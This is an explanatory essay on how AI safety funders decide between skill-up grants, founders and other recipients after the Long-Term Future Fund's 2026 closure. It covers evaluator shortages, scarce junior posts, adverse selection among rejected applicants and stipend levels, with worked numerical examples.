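The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026, when money was easier to find than it had been for years. In the announcement, Caleb Parikh explained that he and other managers had work they considered more valuable. He also found that the grants he liked best often created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds. He listed grants to individuals among the legally complex kinds. A skill-up grant can therefore take a lot of staff time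 even when the sum is small.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. It set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million for the new Transformative AI Fund. Most of the new fund's grants are between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Its starting money of about $1 million would pay for 20 grants of $50,000. It can fund training for researchers, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, but EA Funds thinks the field already has plenty of fellowships, courses and upskilling grants, and far fewer ways to get a new organisation started. Beginners can apply, but would-be founders fit the fund's priorities better.

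Much of the $2.8 million will go through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka started in 2026. Evaluators rank projects, and donors decide how much to trust each evaluator. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, compared with the $9.1 million that the Long-Term Future Fund awarded in the year to March 2023.

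Evaluators normally earn 2% of the money they direct, although Lightcone waived its fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution. At 2%, an evaluator earns $1,000 for recommending a $50,000 skill-up grant and $20,000 for recommending $1 million for an organisation. The larger grant probably takes more work, but not close to 20 times as much, so evaluators who care about the fee have a reason to neglect small grants.

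### Are there too few evaluators?

A grantmaker who had recently left Coefficient Giving estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If it is right, spending $1 billion a year would require each of them to direct $17 million to $33 million a year. He had regularly seen proposals that were plausibly worth funding fail or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

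Coefficient Giving made a similar case when it advertised for grantmakers. It expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and said that with one fewer hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A job advertisement is bound to stress how much the job matters. However, the funder had also closed a call for AI governance proposals to free its staff for other work, which suggests that it was short of evaluators.

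One reader of the advertisement, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that a funder with idle money needs more staff to give it away. They said they could name five organisations, including MATS, that could each make good use of another $10 million. They also pointed out that the Fund's temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work.

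A Coefficient Giving manager answered that such organisations might want a wider range of donors, have only weaker uses for extra money, or be waiting for a review. He also expected new staff to spend much of their time identifying organisations the field lacks and finding people to found them. This takes far longer than assessing applications, so Coefficient Giving is short of staff partly because of how it has chosen to give money.

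Parikh doubts that a lack of "evaluator hours" is the main obstacle to spending billions well. He thinks it matters more to notice important considerations that others underrate and to act on them quickly. In his view, full-time grantmakers struggle with this because they spend little time doing technical work or building organisations, so they rarely know a subject well enough to back an unpopular idea. The Long-Term Future Fund relied mainly on part-time managers for this reason, but the Transformative AI Fund has hired a full-time team.

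The two sides disagree less about skill-up grants than about grantmaking in general. Parikh agrees that dedicated staff help a great deal with small grants, and a beginner's application rarely depends on an overlooked insight about AI. Someone just has to read it, look at the applicant's work and perhaps call a referee.

A funder with spare money and too few staff should compare grants by what they gain per hour of evaluation. If the hypothetical $50,000 skill-up grant, which gains one researcher-year, takes 10 hours to assess, it gains 0.1 researcher-years per hour. A $1.5 million grant to an organisation that gains 10 researcher-years and takes 100 hours to assess would gain the same per hour, despite costing three times as much per researcher-year. If the skill-up grant took 20 hours to assess, the organisation's grant would gain twice as much per hour. Plentiful money can therefore make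 skill-up grants less attractive to a large funder, unless the funder finds a quick way to assess them or pays someone else to do it.

### Mentors and junior posts

Places with a mentor have become harder to get. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants in 2023. More recently, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, put MATS's admission rate at 4% to 7%. MATS has grown from five fellows in its first cohort to about 120, so applications have grown even faster than places. Some of the increase in applications may come from people who apply to many programmes at once, and the admission rates don't show how many rejected applicants were good enough.

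Employers can be short of staff at the same time. Coefficient Giving regularly ends hiring rounds with fewer new grantmakers than it planned, and in May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. A former employee had said it needed fairly senior people, with perhaps six years' experience. A manager there disagreed and named four colleagues who had joined during or soon after university and moved large sums within 18 months. A reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. The manager also conceded that his team can take on only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers to supervise them.

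A shortage of experienced people explains how 20 people can compete for one training place while employers complain that they cannot hire. A beginner trained now won't qualify for a post that requires six years' experience until about 2032, which could be too late if advanced AI arrives soon. A senior security engineer or civil servant who needs six months to learn about AI risk could fill that post in 2027. When experienced people are scarce, funders should probably favour skill-up grants for people who already have experience in another field.

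Scarce junior posts are a more serious problem, because a trainee who gets one may simply keep someone else out. Assume that three-quarters of the safety careers that the hypothetical grant adds come at the expense of equally good candidates, and that a third of the displaced candidates go into capabilities work instead:

| Effect over the whole field | Enough posts | Scarce posts |
|---|---|---|
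| Rise in safety careers | 20 points | 5 points |
| Rise in capabilities careers | 5 points | 10 points |
| Harm ratio above which the grant does net harm | 4 | 0.5 |
| Cost per net researcher-year at a harm ratio of 0.2 | $53,000 | $333,000 |

Ryan Kidd's upper estimate is that a year of capabilities work does 0.2 times as much harm as a year of safety work does good. At that harm ratio, the grant still does some good when posts are scarce, but it costs about six times as much per net researcher-year. Someone who thinks the harm equals the good would reject the grant. Following up with the recipient would not reveal the problem, because the displaced candidate never received a grant.

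Displacement this severe is probably unusual, because some trainees create their own work and a candidate who narrowly misses one job may get the next. Funders can also pay for more posts, but only if there are organisations to offer them and managers to supervise the new staff, and money alone can't quickly produce more of either.

This is the best argument for favouring founders. MATS started as a student side project, and in 2019 it received $250,000 from Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy). The same money would have paid for five of the hypothetical skill-up grants. But MATS is an unusually successful example, which Coefficient Giving likes to cite, and most new organisations will achieve much less. EA Funds expects most of its grants to have little or no effect, and hopes a few great successes will make up for them.

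EA Funds also argues that the supply of founders depends on how much people must give up to try. Many would have to leave a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising, and a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. A skill-up grant could do the same for someone who is likely to start an organisation or manage other people. If that person later hires three juniors, the grant will have made posts less scarce, whereas a grant to a fourth junior would have increased the competition for them.

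### Applicants whom other funders have turned down

As the number of funders grows, rejected applicants have more places to apply. This creates a risk of adverse selection, where the applicants who reach a new funder may be worse than average because better-informed funders have already turned them down. Linchuan Zhang warned new donors about this in 2023, using anonymised cases from his work at the Long-Term Future Fund.

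Perhaps the most common case was an applicant who looked promising but had produced mediocre results with an earlier research grant. In another, Zhang and his colleagues could not tell how the proposed work differed from capabilities research. Others involved credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Some donors had paid for projects because they were confident the fund would do so anyway, only more slowly, but the fund had already rejected several of those projects.

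An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. In this example, 30 of 100 applicants would do well with a grant. The first funder accepts 80% of these good applicants and 20% of the weak ones, so it funds 24 good applicants and 14 weak ones. That leaves 6 good applicants and 56 weak ones. A second funder who judges equally well, but doesn't know about the first funder's decisions, will accept about 5 of the remaining good applicants and 11 of the weak ones. About 30% of the second funder's grants therefore succeed, compared with 63% of the first funder's.

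The problem gets worse with more funders. If rejected applicants keep applying to other funders and each funder judges independently, two funders will between them accept 96% of the good applicants and 36% of the weak ones. Five will accept practically all the good ones and 67% of the weak ones, so the three extra funders mostly add weak applicants.

Beginners are particularly hard to judge in this respect because they have little public work. The best evidence available may be an earlier funder's private knowledge that a training grant led nowhere. But Zhang thought it was often impractical or unethical to publish the reasons for a rejection. Those reasons may rest on confidential information, and a harsh public judgement could damage someone's reputation for years.

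Rejection is not always a bad sign about an applicant. In one of Zhang's cases, another funder made the grant while he was still investigating some worrying signs, and as far as he could tell, none of his fears came true. *ACX Grants*, a programme that covers many subjects besides AI, funded none of the projects of 612 of its 654 applicants in 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the programme turned down some good ideas because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, and others because it lacked the money. A rejection is weaker evidence about an applicant when funders reject more people for lack of time.

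Someone from Manifund, another funding platform, replied to Zhang that a funder should behave like an early investor in start-ups, who can accept 99 failures if the hundredth company is a huge success. Another reader objected that a grant can do harm, whereas an investor can lose only the money. The Manifund commenter illustrated the case for taking risks with 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, for a net gain of 600. If two projects instead did 1,000 units of good each and three did 1,000 units of harm each, the result would be a net loss of 1,000.

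Most skill-up grants seem closer to the first case, since a student who fails usually wastes only a stipend and some time. A funder with spare money can therefore give many rejected beginners a second chance, but it should be much more careful if the earlier funder doubted an applicant's honesty or interest in safety.

### Do generous stipends attract less committed people?

Higher stipends can also change who applies. AI companies have a similar worry about their staff. According to Fore (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is reportedly concerned that AI workers are putting money before the mission, and the company has begun to probe this in interviews. The comparison is loose, because a job that could make someone a millionaire is a much stronger temptation than a training stipend.

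Suppose a modest stipend attracts 100 applicants committed to safety and 20 who mainly want the income. After interviews, the funder accepts 80% of the committed applicants and 30% of the others, so 93% of its grantees are committed. If a higher stipend attracts 80 more people who mainly want the income, that share falls to 73%. The number of grantees who mainly want the income also rises from 6 to 30, and they may take the best-paid job they can get afterwards.

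But a higher stipend also attracts committed people, particularly those with children, debts or a well-paid job to give up. If it brings in another 50 committed applicants, the number of committed grantees rises from 80 to 120, and they make up 80% of all grantees. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the uncommitted grantees do. When money is plentiful, a funder who worries mostly about wasted money should offer the higher stipend, but one who worries about capabilities spillover might not.

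The danger is greatest with beginners, since a stipend may be their best-paid option. Generous stipends are therefore a better idea for experienced people changing careers.

BlueDot Impact's preference for people who have recently done relevant work offers some protection, because someone who has already spent evenings on unpaid safety research has shown more commitment than someone who has only written a good application. But it also favours people with free evenings. A funder could offer people without that time a few hundred dollars to complete a small project, then decide about the full stipend after seeing the result.

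### How funders have responded

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving and BlueDot announced joint evaluation of applications. This gave Coefficient Giving more people to read small applications and let each funder learn of the other's doubts about an applicant. But applicants may now get one decision instead of two. In the invented example, a good applicant has a 96% chance of a grant from at least one of two independent funders, but only an 80% chance if the two act as one. Joint evaluation would have to be considerably more accurate than either funder alone to make up for this.

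Lightcone Commons shares information more widely. It has imported almost all the Long-Term Future Fund applications for which it had permission, and evaluators can show their assessments to donors and to one another. Donors can also give trusted people a budget for immediate grants, which a later round may reimburse. This could help someone whose fellowship ends next month and who can't wait for the next quarterly round. But a commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's closure pointed out that in such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers. Evaluators may then know a good deal about established applicants but almost nothing about a newcomer from another country.

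Funders are also trying to create more employers. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* invites proposals until 18 December 2026 from incubators and accelerators that start new organisations. It also still lists career transition funding as open. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* describes Project Tailwind, which seeks founders and offers them a list of high-priority projects. If these efforts work, they should eventually make junior posts less scarce. At first, though, new organisations will compete with existing ones for the same experienced managers.

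Under one proposal, funders would avoid having to assess beginners by offering bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for specific results, such as reproducing the central claim of a research paper. Evaluators would judge finished work, and an applicant whom every funder had rejected could still win. But people without savings, who most need skill-up grants, can rarely work for six months in the hope of a prize that may go to someone else.
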